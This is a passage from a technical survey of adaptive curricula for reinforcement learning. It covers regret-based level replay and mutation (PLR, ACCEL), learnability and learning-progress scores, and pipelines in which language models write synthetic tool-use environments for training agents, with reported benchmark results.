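PLR can't build on a good level once it finds one. Its next new level is random again, and useful random levels become rarer as the learner improves. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added mutation to robust PLR and called the result ACCEL. In their maze experiments, each round went as follows:

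1. With a 20% chance, generate an empty room, play it without training and compute its positive value loss.
2. Otherwise, choose a saved maze by rank and age, and train on it.
3. Make five random edits to that maze, each of which adds a block, removes a block or moves the goal.
4. Play the edited maze without training and score it.
5. Save mazes whose scores are high enough for a buffer of 4,000.

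Searching by small edits works if they usually change regret only slightly, so that levels similar to a useful one tend to be useful too. The edits don't need to be designed to make levels harder. If an edit seals off the goal, the maze produces little or no positive value loss and is dropped. Other edits leave the route intact but change what the learner sees, or block the route and force the learner to explore. Three descendants of one maze looked similar from the starting tile, but the learner had to search in different directions to reach the goal.

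Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations, or up to 315 edits. They tested it on four copies of the learner, saved after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates. At generation 27, all four copies could solve the maze, but the least-trained copy had the highest positive value loss, so it still had the most to learn. The maze became harder for that copy at generations 45 and 53. At generation 63, only the two most-trained copies achieved a high return. The maze had therefore become harder as the learner improved, without any measure of difficulty such as path length.

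The ACCEL paper compares its method with earlier ones on 12 unfamiliar mazes and on six courses for the two-legged robot, where a score of 300 counts as full marks.

| Method | Mean solve rate, mazes | Mean return, walking |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax designer | 0.05 | −6 |
| PAIRED | 0.39 | −3 |
| Random levels | 0.62 | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 0.71 | 103 |
| ACCEL, editing random levels | 0.88 | 141 |
| ACCEL, editing simple levels | 0.90 | 203 |

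In the mazes, nearly all of ACCEL's advantage over PLR came from editing. In the walking task, editing added 38 points and starting with simple levels added another 62. The maze averages may slightly overstate ACCEL's performance, because the researchers chose its settings using three of the test mazes. But the advantage also held in mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, far larger than any in training, where ACCEL succeeded 53% of the time and PLR 25%. The successful learners had learned a strategy that was roughly to follow the left-hand wall.

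An editor trained to maximise positive value loss did no better than random edits. In a shorter maze experiment, agents trained with this editor solved 74% of the test mazes, compared with 79% for agents trained with random edits and 58% for agents trained without editing.

ACCEL also built walking courses in POET's hardest class, with less than 0.5% as much simulation as POET. Its single agent solved 12% of new courses in that class, compared with 1% for PLR. On six courses taken from POET's runs, however, its average success rate ranged from 0% to 12%. A specialist may do better on its own course, though POET's specialists only had to solve one fixed version of each course.

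### Which parts survive

The benchmark of four-legged robots by Gilewicz and colleagues tests how much ACCEL adds to starting from easy levels. On random terrain like that used in training, ACCEL did no better than easy random levels on most of the five robots. On kinds of terrain that no method had trained on, it scored 2 to 10 percentage points higher than easy random levels on every robot, so editing levels seems to help with transfer to new terrain. But the benchmark's simple success-based curriculum beat ACCEL on three of the five robots on these new kinds of terrain.

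Later work has reused PLR's buffer more than any other part of these methods. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses the same mixture of score and age to choose saved levels, and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies PLR inside a learned world model. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) replays individual problems for a language model, with priorities based on the advantages that GRPO already computes. Later work also uses mutation, although *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) makes tasks harder without using feedback from the learner. Liu and colleagues give their designer a memory of earlier environments.

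*Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these parts to train language models on puzzles. A level is a setting of a puzzle generator. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the level fixes how many numbers there are, how large they can be and which operations are allowed. The system keeps a buffer of levels, samples them by score and age, mutates some and replaces others with random ones.

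The system trains with GRPO, so the score is computed from the group of rollouts instead of a critic. If a model solves a puzzle in *s* of *n* attempts, the puzzle's regret is 1 − *s*/*n* when *s* is at least 1, and 0 when every attempt fails. A level's regret is the average over its recent puzzles. This is close to maximum Monte Carlo, with the group's average in place of the critic's prediction. Like maximum Monte Carlo, it misses the regret of solvable puzzles that the model has never solved.

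On the DICE task, the method reached 71.8 after long training, compared with 33.3 for a baseline that had stopped improving. Faro and colleagues attribute the continued progress mainly to mutation guided by regret. Their model trains on random and mutated levels immediately, which drops robust PLR's central rule of first playing new levels only to score them.

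## What makes an environment useful rather than trivial or hopeless?

Replay and mutation work only as well as the score used to choose which levels to keep. PLR and ACCEL use rough estimates of regret based on the critic's errors. The main alternatives are learnability, which depends on how often the learner succeeds, and learning progress, which depends on how its success changes with practice. Each of these three scores is unreliable on different tasks.

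### Deriving learnability

Suppose a rollout earns a reward *r* of 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The average reward is *p*. Since *r*² = *r* when *r* is 0 or 1, the average of *r*² is also *p*, so the variance of the reward is

E[*r*²] − E[*r*]² = *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The learnability score is zero for tasks that the learner always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when the learner's success rate *p* is 0.5.

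GRPO gets a signal from a group of *G* rollouts only if the group contains both successes and failures, which happens with probability

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

For two rollouts this equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), exactly twice the learnability. Larger groups tolerate more extreme pass rates:

| Pass rate | Learnability | Both outcomes in 2 rollouts | In 8 rollouts | In 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
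| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Another justification treats *p* as the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − *p* as the room left for improvement, so their product is an expected improvement. A proof shows that choosing tasks by learnability maximises expected improvement, but *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) notes that the proof requires a very simplified setting and strong assumptions.

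For example, if a policy has a single parameter θ and succeeds with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the slope of *p* with respect to θ is *p*(1 − *p*). A small increase in θ therefore raises the success rate most at *p* = 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. For a language model, the formula is only a rule of thumb, because the model has billions of parameters and practice on one task changes its success on others.

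### Estimating a pass rate

The pass rate *p* must be estimated from rollouts. With *n* independent rollouts, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.18 for eight rollouts at *p* = 0.5. At that pass rate, 29% of groups of eight will contain either two or fewer passes or six or more.

Pass rates estimated from eight rollouts are often too noisy to rank tasks by how close they are to an even split. If one task has a true pass rate of 50% and another 30%, the 30% task will appear closer to an even split 21% of the time, and the two will appear equally close 25% of the time.

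*GenEnv* (2025), which rewards a designer for tasks whose pass rate is near a chosen target, analyses such errors. Suppose one task's true pass rate is closer to the target than another's, and let δ be a third of the difference between their distances from it. The ranking is correct whenever both estimated pass rates are within δ of their true values. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then limits the chance of a wrong ranking to 4exp(−2*n*δ²), where *n* is the number of rollouts per task. For the tasks above and a target of 50%, keeping this limit under 5% takes about 490 rollouts per task. The bound overstates the number needed, and about 50 would be enough, but that is still six times the usual group size.

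Selection makes the problem worse. Suppose 99 of every 100 random levels have a pass rate of 90% and one has a pass rate of 50%. Eight rollouts split evenly between passes and failures 27% of the time at a 50% pass rate, and only 0.5% of the time at 90%. But the easy levels are so common that they make up 62% of the levels with an even split. A designer that keeps the best of thousands of levels should therefore retest the ones it selects with new rollouts.

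Multiplying the estimated learnability by *n*/(*n* − 1) makes the estimate correct on average. This doesn't reduce the noise, and it doesn't change the ranking if every task gets the same number of rollouts.

Some designers save rollouts by training a model to predict which tasks will be useful. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) explains why predicting the pass rate and aiming for 0.5 can fail. Suppose the predictor can't distinguish questions the learner always solves from questions it never solves. If there are equal numbers of each, it predicts 0.5 for all of them, which looks ideal even though every question has a learnability of zero. *Goldilocks RL* instead trains its predictor on the spread of rewards in each group. That spread is zero for all these questions, so the predictor learns to score them at zero.

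### What regret estimates select

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested how well positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo work with a real critic. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot crosses a cluttered 11-metre-square map using laser range readings. After training a learner with PLR, they collected 2,500 random levels spread evenly across the learner's success rates and computed each level's scores.

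Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the learner had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of the map.

The levels that each method saved show the consequence:

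| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Random levels selected by learnability | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The PLR and ACCEL buffers were hardly better than random levels in learnability. PLR replays its top-ranked levels most often, but the 50 highest-scoring levels also had low learnability.

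Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability, is simpler than PLR. In JaxNav it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and play them without training.
2. Compute *p*(1 − *p*) for each and keep the best 100.
3. Train on those levels for 50 updates, then start again.

To test robustness, the researchers drew 10,000 random but solvable levels, found the ones on which each learner did worst, and ran the learner on those again so that bad luck in the first test wouldn't affect the result. With a single robot, all methods had similar success rates over the whole set, but learners trained on levels chosen for learnability did best on their worst levels. The same was true in Minigrid, the standard maze benchmark, and in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals vary as well as the layout. When four robots shared a map, choosing levels for learnability outperformed all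 the earlier methods on both hand-designed and random maps.

Two further experiments suggest the regret estimates were at fault. PLR and ACCEL both improved when Rutherford and colleagues replaced maximum Monte Carlo with learnability. In single-robot JaxNav, when the researchers removed every unsolvable level in advance, the score 1 − *p* was close to true regret and did as well as learnability. Without that filter it did poorly, because impossible levels received the highest score.

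The exact formula mattered less. Scoring all levels equally if the learner solved them sometimes but not always worked less well than *p*(1 − *p*), but still beat the earlier methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. In JaxNav, results were best when the peak moved from *p* = 0.5 to 0.6, and poor when it moved to 0.99. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out levels the learner always or never solves.

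The extra rollouts took relatively little time in these experiments because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel and the scoring rollouts need no gradients. Training with one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR and 84 for robust PLR. With four robots, it took 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. The extra rollouts would take much longer for a language-model agent, whose rollouts can take minutes each.

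Later researchers have adopted the score. Because of these results, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses it to select levels. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses it to measure how well training levels match a learner's current ability.

However, *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that learnability is zero for a difficult task that is solvable but that the learner has not yet solved. Learnability also did poorly in Mead and colleagues' mazes with keys and locked doors, perhaps because it depends only on whether a rollout succeeded and not on what happened during it.

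Mead and colleagues propose a regret estimate that uses the whole rollout. In a deterministic level, the best policy could reach any state that the learner reached. If the critic's predictions *V* are accurate, this gives

regret ≥ maxₜ [discounted rewards before step *t* + γ^*t* *V*(*s*ₜ)] − *V*(*s*₀).

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.4 at the start and 0.9 when the learner comes near the goal, but the learner then wanders off and fails. Ignoring discounting, the learner's regret is at least 0.5. Positive value loss would give this failure little weight because it counts only results that were better than predicted.

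Mead and colleagues' score averages similar differences over the rollout. In the mazes with keys, PLR did extremely poorly with either of its usual scores, but with the new score it was the strongest of the methods that select random levels. The score also takes far fewer rollouts to estimate than a pass rate. However, a critic that overestimates returns can give an impossible level a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level that the learner has never solved, which brings back part of learnability's blind spot.

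### When true regret stalls learning

Even with better estimates of regret, a designer that rewards regret may keep choosing levels on which the learner cannot reduce it. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

In one example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the learner, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong side earns −1. The learner can do no better than guess, which gives an average return of 0, while a policy given the goal's location would earn 1. The regret is therefore 1.0 in both mazes, and training cannot reduce it.

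The designer can also choose ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so a designer that maximises regret always chooses the T-mazes. A policy that guesses in the T-mazes has a maximum regret of 1.0 whether it solves every ordinary maze or fails them all, so the minimax regret rule treats both outcomes as equally good.

Beukman and colleagues' repair, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, breaks such ties by solving a series of games:

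1. Find a minimax-regret policy and note which levels the designer uses.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every history of observations and actions that can occur on those levels.
3. Remove those levels and find the policy that minimises the largest regret on the rest, changing only behaviour that is not yet fixed.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

In the example, the learner settles on how to behave in the T-mazes in the first game and learns to solve ordinary mazes in the second. Each round preserves the original limit on regret. It also can't increase the largest regret on the remaining levels, because the learner can always keep its previous policy.

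The practical algorithm, ReMiDi, runs robust PLR several times with a new buffer each time. It rejects levels that the learner can't distinguish from those in earlier buffers, and it trains only on the parts of a rollout that could not have happened on the earlier levels.

In experiments where both ReMiDi and ordinary robust PLR used the true regret, robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary mazes, while ReMiDi moved on from T-mazes and did better. The contrast was clearest in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. When the game shows the correct lever, a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so regret can't exceed 2. When the game doesn't show it, the rewards are 10 and −10, and a random guess has a regret of 19.7. Robust PLR practised almost only on games that hid the correct lever, and it failed even when the lever was shown. ReMiDi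 chose correctly every time the lever was shown, and both methods guessed correctly about one time in 64 when it was hidden.

The problem also appeared when the designer could require simulated robots to perform an arbitrary action that they had no way of knowing. On ordinary walking, a four-legged robot averaged a return of 257 when trained with ReMiDi and −50 when trained with robust PLR. A two-legged walker averaged 344 with ReMiDi and 126 with robust PLR.

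Beukman and colleagues built these tests to produce stagnation and acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One policy can often do well on every level, and inaccurate regret estimates focus training on hopeless guesses less precisely than true regret does. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories are possible on which levels. The researchers could compute this in their experiments, but a designer usually can't.

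### A convergence guarantee for regret

Regret still has a theoretical advantage over learnability, because a designer that maximises regret is the learner's direct opponent. One that maximises learnability isn't, since a rise in the learner's pass rate from 10% to 50% increases both the learner's return and the learnability.

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use this opposition to prove that training converges, where earlier theorems only described what would be true if it did. Their designer has a fixed list of levels and adjusts the probability *y*ᵢ of choosing each one. If level *i* has score *s*ᵢ, the designer maximises

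Σ *y*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + α*H*(*y*),

where *H*(*y*) is the entropy, which is largest when all levels are equally likely. Without the entropy term, the designer would always choose the level with the highest score, and a tiny change in the scores could make it switch completely. With this term, its best choice is to make *y*ᵢ proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ/α), which changes smoothly. For two levels with regrets of 0.5 and 0.3 and α = 0.1, the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

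The learner also takes much smaller steps than the designer, so the designer can keep up. Under these conditions, the policy at some point comes close to a state where no small change in its parameters would improve its result against the designer's best reply. This state may be only a local optimum, and the policy can get worse afterwards. The version that Monette and colleagues tested replaces levels during training and drops some of the proof's other assumptions.

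No single score was best in all their experiments. In Minigrid, where they could compute true regret, scoring environments by regret produced the most robust learners by a wide margin. In XLand-Minigrid, their method clearly beat earlier ones only when it used learnability.

The usual form of learnability requires a binary reward, but Monette and colleagues extended it to graded rewards. They multiply the standard deviation of a level's returns by a bell curve centred on the average return over all levels. They added the bell curve because, in several environments, the variance of the returns was high on levels where the learner did very badly. This score beat the strongest earlier method in Craftax, a survival game.

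*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) proves that when a model learns from worked solutions instead of rewards, an adaptive curriculum can greatly reduce the number of solutions needed. As the tolerated error ε shrinks, the number of available problems must grow roughly in proportion to 1/ε, but the number that need a worked solution grows only with a power of log(1/ε). Going from 10% error to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many problems but far fewer than ten times as many solutions.

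### Learning progress

Learning progress is the change in a learner's success rate on a task after practice. It measures what a designer wants more directly than regret or learnability does, but its estimate is the difference between two noisy pass rates. With eight rollouts before practice and eight after, the standard deviation of that difference is 25 percentage points when the pass rate is near 50%. A single update may change the pass rate by only a point or two. Reducing the standard deviation to 2.5 points, enough to detect a rise of five, would take 800 rollouts before practice and 800 after.

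*PACE* avoids the second set of rollouts. It plays a new level, makes a trial update and measures how far the policy's parameters move. If *g* is the gradient of the learner's objective on the level and α is the step size, the update is Δθ = α*g*, and the objective improves by approximately

*g* · Δθ = ‖Δθ‖²/α.

The method then discards the trial update and keeps the level if its score is high enough. On unfamiliar MiniGrid mazes, the method's average score after discarding the top and bottom quarters of results was 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the best earlier method.

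*PACE* presents the derivation, which assumes an exact gradient, as motivation rather than as a description of real training. A gradient estimated from a few rollouts is noisy, and the noise also moves the parameters. A lucky guess in a T-maze could therefore produce a high score even when there is nothing to learn.

A cheaper approach uses running averages of results from rollouts that training has already produced. One average responds quickly to new results and the other slowly, and the gap between them shows whether success is changing. A newly generated environment has no past results, however, so Liu and colleagues grouped environments by skill, such as spatial reasoning, and tested the score

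|average return on the environment − slow average for its skill|.

This measures how unusual an environment is, not how fast the learner is improving. The example below uses rewards of 0 and 1 and a slow average of 0.5:

| Task | Success before practice | Success after practice | True regret before | Learnability before | Learning progress | Deviation from slow average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
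| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Improving | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
| T-maze | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Because the deviation is unsigned, mastered and hopeless tasks both get the highest score, while the one task the learner is learning from gets zero. Using a signed deviation would favour either the easiest tasks or the hardest ones.

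A designer trained with this score still raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks by 5.7 points, while Liu and colleagues' main method raised it by 8.1. That method combines hint-based regret with a larger bonus for environments that the learner wins 40–60% of the time, so it's unclear how much of its advantage comes from regret.

### Duplicates, irrelevant tasks and luck

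Scores for individual tasks don't reveal repetition. If a maze has a pass rate of 50%, a batch of 24 copies has the highest possible average learnability, although practice on one copy teaches most of what the others could. Liu and colleagues removed the documents that their designer drew on, and it then produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct items in a set, was about 4 for 100 of this designer's environments, compared with 68 for the full system. The designer received rewards for regret and difficulty both with and without the documents, so those rewards didn't prevent the repetition.

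The scores also don't measure whether a task is relevant to the learner's intended use. If a model meant to repair software won half its games of an invented card game, the game would get the maximum learnability score. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists relevance, diversity and solvability as conditions for generated tasks to be useful. Rutherford and colleagues describe an extension of learnability that also considers how closely a task is related to the tasks that matter, but the designer has to know those tasks in advance.

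Learnability can also be high because of luck rather than partial skill. Guessing succeeds 50% of the time in the T-mazes where a regret-based designer gets stuck, so these mazes also receive the maximum learnability. In the game with a hidden lever, guessing succeeds only one time in 64. Its learnability is therefore 0.015, and a designer would mostly avoid it. Learnability protects against stagnation only when guesses rarely succeed.

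The same problem affects language models. If a model guesses blindly on a yes-or-no question, 99% of its groups of eight rollouts will contain both right and wrong answers, and GRPO will reinforce whichever guesses happened to be right. Blind guessing on a question with four options still gives 75% of the maximum learnability. A single group of rollouts can't show whether the learner is guessing or has half acquired a skill. The difference appears only with practice, when the pass rate rises for the skill but not for the guess.

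## How does a language model write a complete environment?

Replay and mutation search among the levels of one environment. In a maze environment, for example, a person wrote the rules of movement, the reward and the list of free parameters. A designer can rearrange the maze by changing those parameters, but no setting of them will produce a booking system. A designer that writes programs can also change the rules, the reward and the list of parameters.

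Random search doesn't work well on programs because a random change to a Python file usually breaks it. ACCEL could edit mazes at random because any arrangement of blocks is still a maze. Language models make the search practical because most of the code they write runs. They can also produce roughly the right parts for a shop or a clinic's appointment system without being given a list.

An early example is OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Antoine Cully and Jeff Clune published in 2024. Language models propose a task for a simulated robot, write the code for it, and judge whether it is interestingly different from similar tasks in an archive. This judgement can detect repetition that pass rates and regret do not. Enhanced POET compared agents' rankings, whereas OMNI-EPIC relies on what a model has learned from human writing about what people find interesting. Designers therefore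 don't need a formula for interestingness, but the method will miss whatever the model overlooks.

### Building a music service

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called Agent World Model, which used GPT-5 to write 1,000 small imitations of apps and websites. Despite the pipeline's name, each environment is ordinary code around a database and contains no neural world model. One environment, an imitation of Spotify, shows what each stage of the pipeline produces.

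The first stage produces scenarios, which are short descriptions of services. The pipeline starts with the names of 100 popular websites and asks the model for more services until it has 1,000. It drops near-duplicates and limits common categories such as online shops. It keeps only services that mainly create, read, update and delete records. Spotify qualifies because a program can imitate playlists and followed artists without playing any music. The pipeline excludes news sites and search engines because invented articles and search rankings would be of little use.

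Next, the model writes ten tasks for the scenario. One of the Spotify tasks is to find the song "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to the user's existing playlist, "Driving Vibes". Each task must include all the details the agent needs and be possible to complete through tool calls alone, with the user already logged in. The model writes the tasks before the software because they serve as the software's requirements.

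The model then designs a database that can support the ten tasks. The Spotify database has 25 tables, including users, artists, tracks and playlists, with links between them, such as from each playlist to its owner. The model also fills the tables with invented records. For the example task, the song and the playlist must exist, and the song must not be on the playlist yet.

The fourth stage creates the tools that let the agent use the database. The model writes a specification that lists each tool with its inputs and outputs, then writes the code. In pilot experiments, writing the code without a specification often produced inconsistent tools. The Spotify environment has 45 tools in about 2,400 lines of Python. An agent might search for a track, list the user's playlists and then add the track to the right one. In decision-process terms, the database holds the hidden state, a tool call is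 an action, the tool's response is an observation, and the code behind the tools is the transition function.

Finally, the model writes a verification function for each task. The function compares the database before and after the rollout and, in the example task, reports whether the song was added to the playlist. GPT-5 uses this report and a transcript of the rollout to score the task: 1 if it was completed, 0.1 if it was partly completed, and 0 otherwise. The function for the example task checks only one playlist. If the agent added the song but also deleted a different playlist, the report would not show the deletion, and GPT-5 would have to find it in the transcript.

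### Errors and costs

The pipeline tests the database, the sample records and the tool code by running them. If any of them crashes, the model gets a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. About 87–88% of these components worked on the first attempt.

This catches code that crashes but not code that runs and does the wrong thing. Two language models reviewed 100 of the finished environments. One found bugs in 74% of them and judged that bugs blocked 14% of the tasks. The other found bugs in 83% and judged that they blocked 11.5% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues inspected the bugs by hand and traced 44% to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values. The pipeline's instructions probably contribute to these bugs, because they forbid the model to write error handling. Most of the bugs rarely matter in practice, and only about 4% of rollouts ran into an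 environment error during training.

The full collection has 10,000 tasks. An average environment has 35 tools, 18.5 tables and nearly 2,000 lines of code. Generating 100 environments cost about $57, which is less than ten cents per task and thousands of times cheaper than a typical hand-built one. However, the generated environments are quite different from hand-built ones. The imitation of Spotify has no graphical interface or login, and an average environment holds only about 129 records.

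### Results on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Limited compute restricted them to 526 of the environments, with 3,315 tasks. Each GRPO update used 64 tasks with 16 rollouts each, so 1,024 copies of the environments ran at once, each with its own database. A badly formed tool call ended the rollout with a reward of −1. Training lasted at most 96 updates, enough to use each task about twice.

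The models were tested on three benchmarks that were not used to generate the environments. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly. τ²-bench simulates customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. MCP-Universe uses real services, such as maps and financial data.

The researchers also tested two alternatives. In one, they used the same tasks and tools, but GPT-5 made up the response to every tool call. The other was a set of models from *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) that had already been trained on 191 code environments.

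| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | GPT-5 as simulator | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3 | 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3 | 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | – | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench | 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | – | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
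| MCP-Universe | 8B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe | 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 12.3 |

Agent World Model improved every score, but EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench at both sizes where the two could be compared. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks EnvScaler started from may overlap with that benchmark.

Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. The MCP-Universe percentages imply 179 tasks, so the 8B model went from solving 12 tasks to 20, and the 4B model from 11 to 12. On BFCLv3, nearly all of the 8B model's improvement came from single-turn requests. Its score in one single-turn category rose from 59.6 to 80.4, while its multi-turn score rose only from 43.9 to 45.0, even though it had trained on tasks with many steps. Familiarity with the format may explain part of the improvement, because the researchers adapted the benchmarks so that models called every tool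 through the same general-purpose function they had used in training.

The gains also depended on how much of its history the model received. In the main experiments, it received only its most recent turns, in both training and testing. When the researchers trained the 4B model on the same environments but gave it its full history at both stages, it scored 55.4, 15.9 and 6.2 on the three benchmarks, almost the same as before training.

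### Starting from tasks, tools or solutions

Agent World Model needs only a list of website names. Other pipelines start with more input, which changes what they can guarantee and how they control difficulty.

In EnvScaler, Song and colleagues took two public collections of tool-use tasks and asked a language model what kind of environment each task implied. After duplicates were removed, the model wrote each environment as a Python class, with the state stored in its attributes and one method for each tool. For each scenario, the model generated the records and then wrote a task to fit them, the reverse of Agent World Model's order. The reward is the fraction of checklist items that the final state satisfies. Each environment cost about $1 to build and test, and each scenario within it cost about six cents.

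Song and colleagues first trained their models to imitate a larger model's rollouts and then used reinforcement learning. On the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 28.9 to 37.0 after imitation and to 41.9 after both steps. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 37.6, so the environments were useful even without a larger model to imitate.

*AutoForge* starts with the documentation for a set of tools. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoForge*, generate tasks as follows:

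1. A language model designs a database and writes working code for the tools.
2. It draws a graph of the tools, with an arrow from one to another if the first tool's output could be the second one's input.
3. Random walks through the graph produce sequences of tool calls.
4. The model merges sequences and adds steps that require reasoning, such as adding up the prices that a tool returned.
5. It fills the database with records and writes a task that calls for the sequence.
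6. The pipeline runs the sequence and saves the resulting database as the correct answer.

The designer can therefore make a task harder by lengthening or complicating the sequence. A rollout earns 1 if its final database matches the saved one and 0 otherwise. The agent can reach the same result through different steps, but even a harmless extra change to the database counts as failure.

Cai and colleagues used only 10 environments and 1,078 tasks to raise a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the telecoms part of τ²-bench from 26.3 to 76.3. The model's score rose from 58.8 to 74.8 on the retail part and from 58 to 62 on the airline part. The training combined imitation of successful rollouts with reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues describe τ²-bench as in-domain for their model, so these gains are weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar environments than Agent World Model's.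 Part of the remaining gap in telecoms came from errors by the simulated customer, which also has to use tools. When GPT-5 played the customer instead of GPT-4.1, the same trained agent scored 90.4.

CodeGym turns coding problems into environments where an agent has to call tools. Endless Terminals procedurally generates tasks for an agent to do at the command line.

### Writing the solution first

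In *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a language model writes a blueprint before any database exists. The blueprint describes how to solve the task, what information the solution needs and how to check the answer. The pipeline then builds an environment around it.

In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether the company's Asia-Pacific vendors are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The blueprint requires the agent to select the right deliveries from one table, calculate the share that arrived on time, and compare it with a target in another table. The pipeline creates both tables and runs the solution on them, which gives 78 on-time deliveries out of 96, or 81.25%, against a target of 90%.

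The blueprint also adds traps. Twelve deliveries carry an outdated category label, and eight belong to vendors that have moved to another region. The delivery table returns only 50 rows at a time, so an agent that stops after the first page will miss some deliveries. Another policy sets a target of 85%, but for a different measure. An agent that used the 85% target would still conclude correctly that the vendors are falling short, so the verifier also checks which target the agent used.

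Noronha and colleagues compared the difficulty of several sets of office tasks that all used the same seven tools. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each task and called a task hard if the model's average score was below 0.3 and easy if it was at least 0.8.

| Tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model | 4% | 6% | 90% |
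| AutoGym, lower difficulty settings | 10% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, higher difficulty settings | 39% | 10% | 51% |

Agent World Model's tasks were too easy to teach this model much. But a higher share of hard tasks isn't necessarily better for training, because the mixed results that GRPO needs come mainly from the medium group. AutoGym's higher settings cut that group from 34.7% of tasks to 10% for this model, and from 40.5% to 17% for the weaker gpt-oss-120b.

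Noronha and colleagues put the cost of generating a batch of 50 tasks at $100–200, or $2–4 each. They have trained only one model, with 8 billion parameters, on AutoGym's tasks. The reward signal was clear, but most of the evidence for AutoGym concerns the difficulty and quality of its tasks, not how much a model improves by training on them.

### Letting a neural network play the environment

A designer can have a neural network produce each observation instead of writing a program to do it. Li and colleagues divide these networks by whether they generate images, words or internal numerical representations. Some are world models, which learn from recorded experience to predict what follows an action. A general-purpose language model can also simulate the environment without further training, given a description of the tools.

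*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took this last approach. A large language model invented 15,096 tasks based on descriptions of imaginary people, such as an engineer investigating a database fault. Each task had its own tools, about four on average. The model then removed important details from the instructions, so the agent had to ask the user for them. During training, a 30-billion-parameter model simulated both the user and the tools, and no one wrote code for the tools.

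The obvious weakness of this approach is inconsistency. Cai and colleagues object that a language model can give different answers to the same tool call. If one rollout gets a helpful answer and another doesn't, GRPO will reward the first as though the agent had caused the difference.

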